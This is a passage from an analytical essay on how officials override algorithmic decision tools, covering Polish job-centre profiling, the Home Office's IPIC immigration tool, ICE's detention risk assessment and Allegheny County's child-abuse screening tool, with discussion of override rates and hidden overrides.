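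A newer experiment found the opposite of the 2020 result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) report that letting merchants at a spare-parts chain override the forecasts fed into an inventory algorithm raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with automation alone. A larger share of new products is unlikely to explain the difference, since Kesavan and colleagues classed only 521 of the 17,476 products as growing. It may matter more that merchants in the earlier experiment replaced the software's final recommendation, whereas here they corrected one input and left the algorithm to calculate the rest. This is only a plausible explanation, because the experiments may have differed in other ways too. Still, the result contradicts any general rule that people make a good tool worse.

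### Why a justified override can look like a mistake

An organisation that knows its tool performs better than its managers on average has reason to distrust overrides. About four in five overrides at the second car-parts retailer were wrong, so a supervisor who knew only that a manager had overridden the model should have guessed that the manager was wrong. Managers who expect to be judged this way will want a very good reason before they override the tool. Someone who objects to a decision faces the same presumption, because they are asking a reviewer for an override, and overrides usually turn out badly.

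But a tool can be better on average and still be inaccurate for a minority of cases. Suppose a firm assesses 1,000 applicants with a test that is inaccurate for 50 of them because they have unusual histories, such as careers spent mostly abroad. The firm's recruiters are less accurate than the test on ordinary applicants, but their accuracy is the same for both groups.

| Applicants | Number | Test is right | Recruiters are right |
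| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 950 | 855 (90%) | 760 (80%) |
| Unusual | 50 | 20 (40%) | 40 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 875 (87.5%) | 800 (80%) |

If the firm has to use either the test or the recruiters for everybody, it should use the test. But letting recruiters decide the 50 unusual cases, and using the test for the rest, would raise the number of correct decisions to 895. If one of those 50 people objects, the test's overall accuracy of 87.5% is the wrong figure to cite, because the test is wrong 60% of the time for people like them.

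The difficulty is recognising who is unusual. Each unusual case that recruiters take over adds 0.4 correct decisions on average, while each ordinary case loses 0.1. The policy therefore helps only if they take over fewer than four ordinary cases for every unusual one. Deciding 200 ordinary cases along with the 50 unusual ones would erase the gain. Recruiters who make many exceptions could therefore have poor results even if they were right about every unusual applicant.

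An objection can help here because it may contain a fact that makes the case unusual. Many people with ordinary cases also believe theirs is special, so the reviewer has to check whether the fact is true and whether the tool already accounts for it. For example, a reviewer who adjusts for a gap in employment will count it twice if the test already accounts for it.

Hoffman and colleagues mention capping the number of exceptions as a compromise. A cap would encourage recruiters to save exceptions for the cases they feel surest about. But an applicant with a sound objection could lose because the recruiter had already used up that month's allowance on other people. Asking recruiters for a checkable reason for each exception avoids this but takes more staff time.

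Banning exceptions would also make the test harder to check. The researchers could compare red recruits with green ones only because recruiters had hired some reds. A firm that never hires reds when better-graded applicants are available will learn little about how reds would have performed, and may not notice if the test becomes less accurate for some group.

The argument for deferring to a tool also depends on someone having compared the tool with the staff who use it. The hiring firms and retailers could measure outcomes within months. An organisation that has never made this comparison has no basis for treating an override as a probable mistake.

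## Job-centre clerks in Poland and immigration caseworkers in Britain

From 2014 to 2019, clerks in Polish job centres could change a computer's classification of an unemployed person if they typed in a reason. Caseworkers at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, follow a similar rule when software recommends someone for immigration enforcement. Staff in both systems can accept the computer's result without explaining why. Requiring reasons only for overrides makes sense when a tool has been tested, because people who override a tested tool are usually mistaken. But the Polish ministry built its tool without analysing what unemployed people needed, and the Home Office has disclosed little about how it tests its software.

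### How the Polish system sorted people

Polish job centres had few places on programmes such as training or subsidised work. In 2011 fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people took part in one, while around 90% belonged to a group the law treated as a priority, so clerks had wide discretion over who got a place. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by the sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how policymakers presented profiling as an objective replacement for the clerks' subjective judgements.

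The profile came from a questionnaire with 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, such as age, sex and education. The clerk interviewed the person and chose the other 16 answers from fixed lists. The software then calculated the profile:

1. It gave each answer, or combination of answers, between 0 and 8 points. More points meant that the person seemed harder to employ.
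2. It counted the points towards one of two variables, "distance from the labour market" or "readiness to enter or return to the labour market".
3. It added up the points for each variable and applied a coefficient.
4. It compared the results with fixed cut-offs and recommended one of three profiles.

The profile determined which programmes a person could apply for. People in profile II had the most obligations and could lose all their entitlements if they did not cooperate.

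Under the law, help was supposed to be appropriate to each person's needs. According to an internal ministry report, the developers adjusted the formula to put as close as possible to 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. They tested versions on data from a pilot in 24 job centres until they got the proportions they wanted. They did not estimate anyone's chances of finding work. In 2015, after parliament had passed the law, the ministry changed the target to 15–70–15, which it expected to affect the classification of more than a tenth of unemployed people.

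The real proportions matched neither target, according to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from a Berlin institute for internet research.

| Profile | Assessed employability | Help available | Original target | Actual share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Highest | Job placement, and some other services if justified | 20% | 2% |
| II | Average | The widest range, if funds allowed | 60% | 65% |
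| III | Lowest | No regular programmes, only optional or outsourced ones that job centres seldom ran | 20% | 33% |

A third of unemployed people lost access to nearly all programmes because of cut-offs the ministry had set to ration places. The formula made no predictions that anyone could check against later events, so the ministry could not defend a low override rate by saying the tool was usually right.

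### Few corrections, but little trust

Clerks had the final say over the profile, but they corrected fewer than 4% of profiles, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022). Their paper, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, studied why clerks so seldom made corrections.

A much lower figure, 0.58%, also circulates. It comes from a letter that the ministry sent to job-centre directors in 2015, which the two sociologists quoted in their earlier article. The letter can cover only about the first year of the system, whereas the later study also drew on ministry evaluations of 2016 data. Clerks may have corrected more profiles as they got used to the software, or the two figures may count different sets of cases. For the system as a whole, it is safer to say that clerks changed fewer than 4% of the recommendations.

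Nearly half of the clerks (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once when the 0.58% figure was recorded, so many of them knew how to do it. The 2022 study found that clerks were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it, so automation bias probably does not explain most of their agreement with it.

Polish clerks had practical reasons not to change a profile. They had to type a justification for each change, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all such changes. They also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each clerk, and interviews that December lasted an average of 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the clerk had to fill in. A justification that took two minutes to write would have lengthened the average interview by almost 40%.

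In its handbook, the ministry also told clerks that they could change a profile when a person's attitude seemed not to match their answers, and warned that unemployed people might lie to get help. Clerks who followed this advice would have been overriding profiles because they doubted applicants' answers, which would not have corrected any faults in the formula.

### Changing the answers instead of the profile

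A clerk could also get a different profile by entering different answers. The ministry advised clerks not to show interviewees the list of possible answers, and interviewees could not see which ones the clerk had ticked.

One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work. Its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record, although people regularly mentioned both. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that some clerks picked the nearest answer, such as "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem was having no address to give an employer. Others asked whether a problem on the list, such as poor health, also applied. A clerk might also decide that a homeless person belonged in profile III and make sure they ended up there, whatever the score. HIIG describes clerks who instead adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person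 wanted.

Such a clerk was not necessarily falsifying anything. Another question was what people were able or ready to do to improve their chances of finding work, and one of the answers was commuting for more than an hour and a half each way. If someone would do that only for high enough pay, the clerk had to decide whether to count it as a yes. A clerk who chose the reading that led to the profile they preferred had in effect overridden the software, but the system recorded only the answer, not the override.

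Recorded override rates are misleading because they miss cases where clerks adjust the answers to get a different result. Suppose clerks want a different result in 100 out of 1,000 cases. In 30 they change the profile openly, and in the other 70 they adjust the answers. The system reports an override rate of 3%, although clerks changed the result in 10% of cases, and it counts the 70 adjusted cases as agreement with the software. The number of adjusted cases in Poland is unknown, because an adjusted answer looks the same as any other.

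Hidden overrides also keep the organisation from learning what is wrong with the tool. If a clerk records homelessness as "too much competition", the ministry's data will show a competitive job market rather than a questionnaire with no answer for homelessness. Any later attempt to improve the formula would start from those data.

No one can check whether hidden overrides are fair, either. A clerk who quietly moves a struggling applicant into profile II may be helping them, but one who puts every homeless person into profile III is applying a personal rule that shuts them out of nearly all programmes. An open override at least comes with a reason that a supervisor could question.

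### No appeal, and a ruling on other grounds

Some of the people the sociologists interviewed had not realised that they were being profiled, or did not know which profile they had. They could not appeal to the administration against the result, so they had no formal way to correct a wrong profile, even if a clerk was willing to listen.

The ministry kept the formula secret, saying that people would otherwise tailor their answers to it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish watchdog, sought its release, and in 2016 an administrative court ruled that the formula was public information. Researchers who then compared it with the law found, for example, that the questionnaire treated willingness to work without a contract as a sign of a good attitude, although Polish law requires a written employment contract. Clerks reviewing individual cases would have had little chance of exposing such a fault,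 because the scoring was hidden from them too.

Poland's Ombudsman challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against the government in 2018. A ministerial regulation listed the personal data to be used for profiling, and the Tribunal held that this list had to be set by statute. It did not rule on whether the profiles were accurate or whether the clerks' review was meaningful. In principle the government could have kept the system by moving the list into a statute, but it withdrew profiling in 2019.

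### What a Home Office caseworker sees

The Home Office first piloted its tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), in 2016. IPIC applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends people for action. This can mean preparing their removal from the UK, detaining them when they report to an immigration centre, or passing their details to other public bodies, which may then stop their benefits or charge them for health care.

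Most of what the public knows about IPIC comes from heavily redacted training manuals that the Home Office released to the campaign group Privacy International. The group's 2025 complaint about the tool, *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office*, describes the manuals in detail. A caseworker preparing removals sees tabs for the person's details, documents, reporting status, barriers to removal, harm, family status and vulnerability. They can accept IPIC's recommendation, reject it or put it on hold.

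| | Accept | Reject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason | None | A choice from a drop-down menu, with an optional comment |
| Further work | Enter the action in the main casework system | Update other systems so that IPIC does not recommend the person again |
| Time to change the decision | 5 days | 20 days |

IPIC recommends only enforcement steps, so a caseworker has to give a reason for leaving a person alone, but not for taking the case further.

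Privacy International calls these features "design nudges". In an earlier analysis, *Automating the hostile environment*, it asked what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from approving recommendations because that is less work. The concern is reasonable, but accepting a recommendation also creates some work, and picking an item from a menu takes seconds, much less effort than the typed justification in Poland.

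The time limits probably hardly influence the caseworker's first decision, since they apply only afterwards. They matter more for correcting mistakes. The Home Office has 20 days to reconsider a decision to leave someone alone, but only five to reconsider a decision to proceed. The person concerned can't help catch an error in those five days, because nobody tells them about the recommendation.

According to the manual, the menu of reasons is meant "to assist in identifying issues in the business rules and/or data". If many caseworkers rejected recommendations because of an out-of-date address, the Home Office could look for the fault in its records. But its evaluation of the pilot found that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often, and recommended changing the options. Caseworkers who choose "not listed" still have to take the extra step, but unless they add a comment, the developers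 get almost no information about what went wrong.

The manuals give less guidance on how to review a case. Caseworkers are supposed to accept a recommendation only if it is appropriate, and several manuals refer them to two other Home Office databases, but the manuals do not explain how to weigh what they find there. To detain someone lawfully, an official must consider how soon the person can be removed, what risk they pose and how vulnerable they are. Privacy International argues that IPIC's review process discourages caseworkers from considering these factors.

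As evidence, it cites the files of a law firm's clients, where it says the rejected recommendations involved only clear-cut obstacles such as a missing travel document. This evidence is weak because the files come from a single firm and a caseworker may give a simple reason after a careful review. The manuals show what the Home Office asks of its staff, but not how carefully staff read each case.

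### The complaint and the missing acceptance rate

Privacy International complained to the ICO on 18 August 2025. It argued that human review of IPIC's recommendations may be so weak that some of them amount to automated decisions, and that the people affected have no way to make representations about them. According to *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, Privacy International wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using personal data in the tool, or at least to bring its use within the law.

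The Home Office said in earlier correspondence about the manuals that IPIC only makes recommendations, that the department encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that nothing happens until someone enters the action in another system. It also denied that IPIC decides immigration applications or bail conditions. Privacy International accepts that this may be strictly true, but says a recommendation can still lead to detention or removal. They disagree about whether the real decision comes when the caseworker accepts the recommendation or later, and the answer may differ between uses of the tool. The answer would also affect whether the UK's right to make representations applies.

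Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*, published that August, included no Home Office reply to the complaint itself.

The ICO's *Home Office* (2024), a decision on Privacy International's freedom of information request about IPIC, allowed the Home Office to keep some details secret. It also stated that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool and involved no profiling, although the Home Office's own data protection assessment had accepted that it did involve profiling. The decision does not settle the 2025 complaint, because the ICO treated the arguments about data protection law as a separate matter.

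Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating, but there was no sign of a public ruling as of early December 2026. Privacy International's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, lists no outcome. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), an October report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, still described IPIC as "opaque".

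In November 2026 the ICO reprimanded the Home Office over Helios, a watchlist system used at the border. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes staff who could see errors but not correct them. Under the previous system, a dedicated team had fixed mistakes in real time. In the ten days after Helios replaced that system in October 2024, staff sent the team 87 requests for corrections that it could no longer make. The Home Office had also told staff to leave personal information out of their error reports, so it was almost impossible to tell whose record was wrong. The reprimand does not cover how caseworkers use IPIC, but it shows that staff who notice a mistake may still be unable to correct it.

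The Home Office has not published an acceptance rate for IPIC. The closest available evidence is the pilot evaluation's mention of an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier systems, which Privacy International quotes without a figure. Acceptance could have risen because the recommendations were better or because staff examined them less. The Home Office could presumably calculate the rate, since managers can produce reports on all IPIC activity over the past week, month or six months. Publishing a single percentage seems unlikely to help anyone evade immigration control.

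The complaint also covers another tool, which recommended whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag or switch to a handheld tracker. Officials ended tracking in only 0.9% of reviews over about three months in 2023. This is not an override rate, because it counts only decisions to end tracking, which the tool never recommended, and does not measure how often officials disagreed with its choice between tag and tracker. According to the complaint, the tool also produced no form for ending tracking, so an official who thought it should stop had no obvious way to end it. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023.

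### Should staff also explain why they agree?

There is a good case for requiring staff to give reasons when they depart from a tool. People in the same situation should get the same result, and critics of the older Polish system had complained of arbitrary choices that varied from place to place. A clerk who has to explain an exception must think about what makes the case different, and written reasons give an auditor something to check.

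Requiring clerks to explain every decision would take a lot of work. If they change 4% of profiles, it would produce 25 times as many explanations as requiring reasons only for changes. Most would probably be stock phrases, since clerks who agree with a profile often have little to add.

The drawback is that the records then give reasons only for disagreements. A caseworker who accepts a recommendation after reading the whole file leaves the same record as one who accepts it unread. An auditor who checks the reasons will therefore see only the 4% of cases in which someone certainly made a judgement, and can't tell whether anyone did in the other 96%. The rule also makes it easier to agree than to disagree, which is harder to justify with a formula like Poland's than with a tested tool.

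Nobody has measured how much difference it makes by itself to require reasons for overrides. Polish clerks had to give reasons, but they also had heavy caseloads, short interviews and a ministry that could inspect every change. The 2022 study concluded that their reluctance to override depended on the policy and on how each office was run. An agency could measure the rule's effect by requiring reasons for both accepting and overriding the algorithm in some randomly chosen offices, then comparing the results with other offices. It would need to track the answers staff enter as well as the overrides, because a difference in overrides might only reflect how often staff change those answers to get the result they want.

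An agency could also require staff to give a reason whenever a decision denies someone help or exposes them to enforcement, whether or not the computer recommended it. In Poland this would have covered the third of people in profile III, which is far more work than explaining a few corrections. With IPIC, caseworkers would have to give a reason for every recommendation they accept.

A less burdensome option is to ask caseworkers for reasons in a random sample of the recommendations they accept, after they have made the decision. They might have to explain only one acceptance in 20, but they could not predict which. Having a second official decide those cases afresh would help to show whether the reasons reflected a real review.

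## Immigration detention officers in the United States

The Home Office has not said how often its caseworkers accept IPIC's recommendations, but researchers know much more about a similar American tool. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), uses the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend whether to detain people while immigration courts decide if they can stay in the country. ICE introduced it in two regions in July 2012 and everywhere else by the end of January 2013. The scoring rules became public only after academics sued for them (Evans and Koulish, *Manipulating Risk*, 2020).

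ICE rewrote the software several times while officers continued to use it, so researchers can see how changing the tool affects the override rate when the staff stay the same.

### How the assessment works

According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention* (2015), the assessment has 178 data fields and adds 15 to 30 minutes to each interview. It runs in five steps:

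1. The officer records any special vulnerability, such as serious illness, pregnancy or sole care of a child.
2. The software checks whether the law requires detention, as it does for people with certain convictions.
3. It scores the person's danger to the public, mainly from their criminal record, and rates it low, medium or high.
4. It rates the risk that they will abscond in the same way, largely from interview answers about matters such as community ties.
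5. It combines the ratings into a recommendation.

The tool could originally recommend release, detention with the option of release on bond, or detention without bond. It could also leave the choice to a supervisor. The officer says whether they agree and, as in Poland and Britain, must give reasons only if they disagree. A supervisor then makes the final decision, so every case has two human reviewers.

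These reviewers could consider information that the tool did not use. DHS officials acknowledged that it left out some relevant facts, including whether the person had arrived in the country as a child and how long they had lived there lawfully.

ICE also had little evidence that the scores were accurate. Evans and Koulish asked for data supporting the choice and weighting of the risk factors, and DHS produced none. The inspector general found that ICE did not track how many people absconded after the tool recommended releasing them, or how often immigration judges offered bond to people ICE had refused to release.

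### Overrides that made decisions harsher

According to the inspector general's figures, officials overrode the tool in 49,861 of 228,095 cases (21.9%) between 30 July 2012 and the end of 2013. The rate was 26.8% excluding cases that the tool left to a supervisor.

| Recommendation | Cases | Detained without bond | Detained, bond possible | Released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detain without bond | 119,674 | 117,291 | 226 | 2,157 |
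| Detain, bond possible | 64,892 | 42,957 | 17,933 | 4,002 |
| Release | 1,558 | 252 | 267 | 1,039 |
| Supervisor to decide | 41,971 | 17,573 | 12,010 | 12,388 |

Most overrides made the outcome stricter, so the 22% rate may not show independent judgement, even though it is well above the 4% in Polish job centres. In 86% of the overrides, officials refused bond to someone the tool had rated suitable for it. When the tool recommended detention without bond, they departed from it only 2% of the time.

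Many of these overrides may have reflected local policy rather than a judgement about the individual. Evans and Koulish found that training materials told supervisors to override the tool when it conflicted with their local office's policy on bond and detention. A supervisor who refused bond to everyone in some category would have overridden the tool many times without considering each person's circumstances.

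### Editing the tool to match its users

ICE responded to the disagreement by changing the software. In January 2014, headquarters told field offices that it was bringing the recommendations closer to the decisions the offices were already making, so that supervisors would need to override fewer recommendations. The new version gave more weight to criminal records. Over the next eight months, the override rate was 7.6%.

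An edit like this can raise agreement between officials and the software even if officials don't defer to it more than before. If ICE had changed the tool to recommend detention without bond for all 64,892 people in the table's second row, and officials had made the same decisions, overrides would have fallen from 49,861 to 24,837, and the override rate from 21.9% to 10.9%. ICE's actual edits were more selective and could have reduced the rate further by targeting the kinds of cases in which officials usually refused bond.

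Before the edit, an official who refused bond against the tool's advice had to explain why in writing. Once the tool was changed to recommend refusal, the same decision counted as agreement and needed no explanation.

ICE told the inspector general that the lower override rate was a sign of improvement, but that some overrides were desirable. It said the tool's main purpose was to make decisions consistent and align them with ICE's priorities. The inspector general objected that ICE was measuring whether the recommendations matched what officers would have decided anyway. A tool that only reproduces those decisions gives officers no new information, however often they agree with it.

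ICE's edits to the algorithm probably do not explain the whole fall in officers' disagreement with it. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) studied 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the algorithm. Under one early version, the disagreement rate dropped from about 30% to just over 15% in the year after the November 2012 election, although the scoring stayed the same. Koulish and Calvo suggest that officers may have been getting used to the tool. The decline therefore began before the January 2014 edit, but the 21.9% average does not show this.

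Koulish and Calvo also compared that version with one from 2015–16. After years of edits to the tool, officers' disagreement in cases it rated as a high security risk fell from 17.8% to 1.7%, but in low-risk cases it fell only from 32.6% to 20.3%.

Officers' disagreement with the tool also rose when its scoring had not changed, from about 4% to almost 14% under the later version as the 2016 presidential election approached. Koulish and Calvo link this to officers' politics, and report that disagreement in low-risk cases jumped from an average of 26% to 53% two days after the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump. That result is shaky, because it rests on roughly 115 cases a day and a statistical table in the same paper puts disagreement in low-risk cases during those weeks at only 7.4%. The longer rise is harder to dismiss. Because the scoring stayed the same, the tool's faults can't explain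 it unless officers were seeing different kinds of cases.

Later edits moved the tool further from measuring risk. In February 2015 ICE replaced nearly all the factors used to predict absconding with ones based on its enforcement priorities, such as how recently someone had entered the country. It also made the tool more lenient in one respect, by no longer counting minor traffic offences towards the public safety score. But from around this time the tool could no longer recommend bond, according to court evidence from the political scientist David Hausman.

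### The day the tool stopped recommending release

On 5 June 2017 ICE removed release from the tool's possible recommendations. It also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, so the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. An ICE spokesperson confirmed to Vice in 2018 that the agency had removed the release option, and said that deportation officers always made the final decision.

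Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, studied the change as a natural experiment, using a regression discontinuity in time. This method tests whether an outcome jumps on a particular date, beyond any existing trend. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%.

Overrides of detention recommendations became only slightly more common after 5 June. The people ICE arrested just after that date were presumably similar to those arrested just before, and officers had the same legal power to release them. If officers had been deciding each case for themselves, they would have released about as many people as before, and overrides would have risen sharply. Supervisors, who were supposed to be a second check, became more likely to overrule officers who did release someone.

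This is stronger evidence than a low override rate, because the recommendations changed overnight and the decisions moved with them.

It is less clear which part of the edit mattered most, because Hausman could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of changes to the flight-risk scores. The cut in referrals to supervisors may also have mattered. In 2012–13, 63% of all releases came from cases that the tool had left to a supervisor, and only 5% from cases in which it had recommended release. ICE had changed the tool several times by 2017, so those proportions may have changed. But if they were still roughly similar, many people lost their chance of release because the tool now recommended detention where it had previously made no recommendation.

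Hausman found that before the change, officers overrode release recommendations well over half the time but almost never overrode recommendations to detain. General automation bias would have led them to accept both. Hausman suggests the pattern may arise because officers, unlike judges in criminal courts, are not independent of their managers. The inspector general's earlier table gives an override rate of one-third for release recommendations, so officers may have become less willing to follow them, or the two counts may not be comparable.

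### Were officers following the software or the policy?

Officers might have released fewer people whatever the software recommended, because Trump had taken office in January 2017 promising tougher immigration enforcement. But a policy that took hold gradually over that spring would not explain a sudden drop on 5 June, and neither would a gradual change in the kinds of people ICE was arresting.

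A policy that took effect on the same day as the edit is harder to rule out, and officers could see from the edit what their managers wanted. An officer who noticed that the tool no longer recommended release might have detained more people to comply with managers, even without trusting the software's assessment. Hausman describes the edit as a policy decision that ICE carried out through its software. The randomly chosen scores in the admissions experiment gave no indication of what managers wanted, and those officers' decisions barely changed.

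Managers' wishes seem to have mattered in New York. Judge Hellerstein's 2020 ruling in *Velesaca v. Wolf* includes figures that Hausman prepared for detainees who were suing ICE. From January 2013 until the edit, the New York office released about 16% of people and set a bond for another 13%. From then until September 2019, it released under 2% and set a bond in only four cases. These are averages over long periods, so they can't isolate the effect of the edit. But the software changed nationwide, and the rates fell much more steeply in New York than nationally, which suggests that the office had also adopted a stricter policy of its own.

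ICE denied having a policy against release. It said that officers considered each case individually and that most of the people they arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges. That does not easily explain why, among people the tool rated as low risk on both measures, the share whom the New York office released or offered bond fell from 47% to about 4%. Hellerstein granted an injunction against the alleged policy.

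The remedy depends on whether officers trusted the software or were following orders, since training them to question an algorithm would do little if they were following orders. Either way, two officials reviewed the recommendation, and neither restored the detainee's chance of release that the edit had removed. Hausman's study does not show how many of the additional detainees would have absconded or committed crimes if released, so it measures the recommendation's influence but not whether the decisions got better or worse.

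### Who has to justify what

The inspector general reported on the tool again in June 2024. According to the trade publication HSToday, in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people the tool had recommended for detention, or about 3.5%. The tool had rated 328 of those released as a high risk to public safety and 11,608 as a high flight risk. Inspectors examined a sample of 266 releases and found that officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified 190 of them (71%).

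The finding shows that requiring reasons for overrides does not guarantee that the reasons will be useful, though a poorly explained release may still have been the right decision. Nobody at ICE had been in charge of the process since January 2017, when the agency disbanded the office responsible for it.

HSToday describes no similar check on the roughly 328,000 people whom ICE did not release.

Officers overrode 3.5% of detention recommendations after June 2017, close to the 2% of no-bond recommendations that officials overrode in 2012–13. But the tool recommended detention without bond in about half of all cases in the earlier period and detention in more than nine out of ten after June 2017, so the same reluctance to override affected many more people.

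ICE skipped the assessment for 43% of detainees in fiscal year 2022 and 33% in 2023. Officers in Houston, where few detainees were assessed, told inspectors that each field office could "do things their way".

### Challenging detention without seeing the score

Detainees could not contest the score. Amy Belsher, a lawyer for the New York plaintiffs, told The Intercept that ICE did not show people their risk ratings or the tool's recommendation, and gave them only a basic form saying it had decided to detain them. She said they could not submit evidence before the initial decision, and that ICE had no internal process for challenging the recommendation or the detention. Evans and Koulish found that ICE also withheld the tool's result from the immigration judges who reviewed its decisions.

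Most detainees could ask an immigration judge to release them. These judges work for the Justice Department, not ICE, and can consider any information that either side presents. The plaintiffs alleged in 2020 that judges granted bond to about 40% of detainees after a full hearing. That figure is plausible because judges nationwide had refused bond in about 54% of such hearings since 2001, according to Evans and Koulish.

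Judges can therefore reverse detention decisions at a fairly high rate even when officers almost never depart from a recommendation to detain. The judges were outside ICE's chain of command, and detainees could bring documents and sometimes a lawyer. As with any reversal rate, the 40% does not show how many of ICE's decisions were wrong.

A successful hearing could still come too late to save someone's job or home. Jose Velesaca, one of the plaintiffs, waited 25 days for his first appearance before a judge and another nine for his bond hearing, where the judge refused release because of his drink-driving record. Detainees have to request a hearing themselves, often without a lawyer. Those who win must then pay the bond, and the median set after a hearing was $8,000.

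Some people did not learn that they could ask for a judge's review. Evans and Koulish found that errors in the tool's rules wrongly placed certain people, including some facing removal over domestic violence, in the group that the law requires ICE to detain. ICE then told them in their paperwork that they were not eligible for a judge's review, so they had to insist on a hearing to get one.

### New York since the settlement

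The plaintiffs later complained that ICE was still using the 2017 version of the tool despite the injunction, according to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*. The two sides settled in March 2022. The settlement requires the New York office to consider release in every case, record its assessment of each person and give them a form explaining their rights, according to the Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022), an announcement by lawyers for the detainees.

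These safeguards changed little. City Limits reported that between March 2022 and February 2025 the office released people in 0.8% of cases and set a bond in 0.4%. On 7 August 2025 Judge Hellerstein ordered ICE to comply with the settlement. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* says that ICE had to draw up a compliance plan with the detainees' lawyers, and that the order extended court monitoring by a day for every day ICE remained in breach.

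There appear to be no public figures on how often officers nationwide used or overrode the tool in 2025 or 2026. After the 2024 inspection, ICE promised formal guidance on when to complete an assessment and how to justify a decision, but more paperwork would not necessarily lead to more careful review. The New York office completed the assessment for every detainee in fiscal year 2023, during a period when it released fewer than one person in a hundred.

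## Child-protection screeners and judges who override more often

Some officials depart from their tools far more often than Polish clerks or ICE officers do. Staff on a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania overrode about a third of their tool's strongest recommendations, and judges in Utah departed from theirs in about half of all cases. It is less clear whether officials who override often do so in the right cases.

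### How the Allegheny tool scores a call

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call worker decides whether to "screen in" a report, which sends a social worker to visit the family, or to screen it out. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each report in three steps:

1. For each child, one statistical model estimates the chance that the authorities will place the child outside the home, and another the chance that someone will report the child again. Both use county records on matters such as earlier child-welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice and mental health.
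2. The software converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20.
3. The call worker sees only the highest score. If a child scores 15 for a new report and 17 for placement, the screen shows 17.

If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the software flags the report as a "mandatory screen-in", though the worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval. Other reports get a score but no flag, and the worker decides alone. Strictly speaking, workers can override the tool only on flagged reports, because screening out a report with a score of 12 doesn't contradict it.

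The worker also has the caller's account and can open the county records behind the score.

### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros in place of some families' real histories, so many of the scores workers saw were wrong.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test whether workers followed incorrect scores. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared calls that had similar scores on the screen but different correct scores. Workers who simply followed the screen would have investigated these calls at the same rate. The researchers excluded reports that the county had to investigate by law.

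Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been justified. Social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, but only 15% of the other investigated families.

Workers screened in 66% of the calls that the software flagged and, with a supervisor's approval, screened out the other 34%. They screened in a smaller share of the wrongly flagged calls, 57%, but still investigated most of those families.

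Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later reanalysed the fault in a longer paper with the same main title, using a slightly different sample of 10,946 calls. Their figures imply the displayed score was exactly right for only 22% of calls, although many errors were small. The flag was missing from 69% of calls that should have had one. Workers screened in these calls at the same rate whether or not the flag appeared.

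Only 41 calls were flagged in error. Workers seemed more likely to investigate these than similar unflagged calls, and the investigations were less likely to lead to services. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion, but workers may have deferred to the flag in the one situation where disagreeing required a supervisor's approval. The evidence that workers avoided errors of omission is therefore much stronger than that they avoided errors of commission.

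The fault did not affect calls at random, which complicates the comparison. Families whose scores were too low may have been in more obvious trouble, so workers may not have noticed that the score was wrong. They may have formed their own view from the call and the records and given the score limited weight. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the screen had shown the data behind the score. This implies that workers corrected the fault's effects without knowing about it.

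Screeners also took the tool into account. After its introduction, they investigated 77% of the calls that deserved a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the others, down from 61%. The share of investigations that led to services rose from 14% to 17%.

### Racial disparities and criticism of the tool

Before the county introduced the tool, workers screened in 68% of reports involving black children and 59% of other reports. Afterwards the figures were 62% and 53%, so the gap stayed at nine percentage points. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if the software had made the decisions alone, while investigating the same number of families, the figures would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points. Workers kept the gap smaller than the software would have by considering things the score left out, not by following the score less closely for one group.

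This calculation used the faulty scores, so a repaired tool might have produced a different gap. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that workers investigated the right families in either group.

Green describes the tool as notably controversial. One concern is that it could reproduce past discrimination, because its predictions rest on government records. Families who have used public services leave more of these records than other families, so asking for help could later count against a family. A worker can disregard a high score but can't correct this pattern across all the families the tool assesses.

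The data also end in December 2017, when most of the tool's users had presumably learned the job without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start after a tool is introduced would be as good at correcting its mistakes.

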